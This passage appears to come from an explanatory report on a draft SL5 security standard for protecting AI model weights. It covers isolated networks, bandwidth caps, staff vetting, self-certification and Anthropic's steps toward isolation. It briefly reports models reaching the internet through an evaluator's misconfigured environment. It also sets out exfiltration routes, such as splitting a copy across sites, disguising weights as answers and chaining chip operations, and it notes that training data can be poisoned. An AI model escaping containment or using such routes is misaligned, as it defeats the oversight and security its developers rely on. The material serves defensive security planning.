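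If research secrets also count as protected, even the CMMC rule would cover much of the company, because the chat system, the shared documents and most researchers' laptops can all hold such secrets. RAND notes that insights are spread across code, documents, communications and people's expertise, unlike weights, which a developer can keep in one place. Deciding what to protect may therefore matter more than choosing between the rules.

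The SL5 draft counts AI research and software among the things to protect. Protecting them is the main reason its outer boundary has to be so wide, and it also causes much of the inconvenience.

### Serving customers

The most obvious objection to isolating the weights is that a developer needs a connection to its customers. Suppose a million people are reading answers at once, at 50 tokens a second each. That would take 1.6 gigabits a second, and an intruder with a connection that fast could copy the 2 terabytes of weights in under three hours. Spreading the customers over 100 sites, each with its own copy of the model and its own bandwidth cap, would raise the time needed at any one site to about 12 days. But an intruder who had got into all 100 could copy a different hundredth of the weights from each and still finish in under three hours.

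Thiergart and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing no public-facing systems on the isolated network. A developer could keep its strongest models inside the network for research and sell weaker ones from ordinary clouds. This is reasonable for a company that earns most of its value from automated research, but today's developers depend on selling access to very capable models. If such a company releases a model a few months after training it, isolation protects the weights only for those months. In the 2025 talk, Thiergart listed as an open question whether a developer at SL5 could keep running models at all.

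Better hardware might eventually help. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes a proposed "secure weight module", a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights and do all computation with them internally. Other machines could send it queries and receive answers, but could not request the weights. Protection would then no longer depend mainly on a slow connection. Existing chips can isolate their memory, but their makers did not design them to withstand sustained attacks by a state.

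Intruders might also disguise stolen weights as the model's answers. Anthropic has built a prototype that runs on its production systems and checks whether answers come from a particular set of weights. It could make this harder, but it would not stop customers from using genuine answers to train an imitation of the model.

### Slower training and slower research

Training one model at several sites may become infeasible, mainly because of delay. Chips that train a model together usually exchange updates every few seconds, and moving the updates by van would make each site work alone for hours. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error, might manage with one exchange a day, but they call the idea speculative and are asking for better ones. Capacity is a smaller problem, because a 2-terabyte drive that spends four hours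 in a van carries data at an average of 1.1 gigabits a second, over 100 times the cap of 10 megabits a second.

A developer could avoid the problem by building one very large site, if it could find enough power and land, but this would leave it more exposed to sabotage or an accident. The single-site rule seems well justified for preventing theft, but it could be one of the most expensive requirements in the draft.

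Research would also slow down. Interpretability researchers, who study a model's internal workings, often try something, look at the result and change a line of code. Inside a weight enclave, every such change would need testing and a new signature. A developer could automate some of the testing, but then the weights' security would depend on the system that approves code, which an intruder would want to control.

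Some government practices would be even more burdensome. Thiergart thinks the extreme separation of information between teams in typical secret US programs would reduce productivity too much for AI companies, and that few engineers would agree to move to a data center in the desert. The draft therefore lets offices join the isolated network, so engineers can stay in the city, although they would work in rooms without windows or phones.

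*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, its models got onto the internet through an outside evaluator's badly configured environment. An isolated network at Anthropic would have prevented this only if the evaluator had been required to work inside it. The draft has no measures specifically for misbehaving models, but says that much of the defense against states should also work against them.

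### A weaker substitute

A former security professional in an online discussion of SL5 was more cynical, predicting that companies will never accept the isolation and supply-chain requirements. In this person's experience, clients asked for a high level of assurance, refused the only measures that could provide it, then adopted something much weaker and treated it as equivalent.

The draft allows this because the developer sets the capability threshold above which a model needs SL5 protection, and could set it just above its current models. The developer's own chief security officer or site manager also accredits the facilities. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge this second problem and ask whether private self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. LOGZONE gave itself a perfect score and the government gave it −170, which is a reason to doubt that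 self-certification does.

Still, outsiders could check some of the requirements quite easily. They could put a large dummy file in a weight enclave and measure how long it takes to send out. If it took only half an hour, the company would have trouble defending a claim to SL5. The control that includes the cap already calls for exfiltration tests, meaning attempts to get data out, although the developer chooses how often to run them.

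### Problems the draft leaves open

Checking staff is one of the hardest tasks. A private company can interview references and search lawful records, but it cannot run a government clearance investigation, and laws in California and Illinois may limit how closely it monitors employees. Many technical staff at US developers are not US citizens, and Thiergart considers the government's clearance process too slow for the industry. The vetting in the draft is meant to come as close to a clearance investigation as a private company can. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that this is enough against the attacker they describe, and suggest that developers may need classified contracts or new laws.

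An air gap does not keep out hostile training data, because the developer collects the data and carries it inside, much as the radio company's staff might carry in a corrupted design tool. The draft requires screening, but Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening fails against sophisticated attackers. The model could therefore learn something harmful from a poisoned document even in a weight enclave that is very good at keeping the weights in.

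It is also uncertain whether long-distance links can withstand attacks by the most capable states, even with two encryption devices on each link. If they cannot, the developer might have to disconnect the San Francisco office from the network and go back to asking engineers to move.

Current commercial AI chips also lack a protection that the draft proposes, which is to accept operations only in an approved order. Without it, an intruder who controlled the computer around a chip might combine several approved operations to copy the weights, even if each operation is harmless alone. This resembles McCullough's example of two secure programs that leak information when connected. Adding the protection would take years and require the manufacturers' cooperation.

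### What developers have done so far

No frontier developer is publicly known to have adopted the draft. Its acknowledgments name OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, but this does not imply that they endorse it.

Anthropic has disclosed the most about trying isolation. In a May 2026 update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October 19, it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security and was running work in it to measure the lost productivity. It had put less effort into comparable physical security. Anthropic now plans to run models in isolated environments "in the near future" and has started putting some of the necessary controls into production. It has not published the productivity results or promised to move its research to an isolated network.

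In a company-wide effort that began in April, Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default and reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and paused most new product features. Most teams had met their targets by early summer. Full isolation would presumably be far more disruptive, since these changes left the company's network connected and let its researchers keep working at their usual desks.

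Timing may be the biggest practical problem. In June 2024, SecurityWeek reported that RAND thought the necessary measures could take five years, close to the task force's target of 2028 or 2029. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by RAND's lead author, Nevo, has since proposed a national effort to reach that level (SL5). But Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could fully automate the work of top research teams, or dramatically speed it up, as soon as early 2027. If both estimates are right, developers will have the models SL5 is meant to protect at least a year before they can reach SL5.
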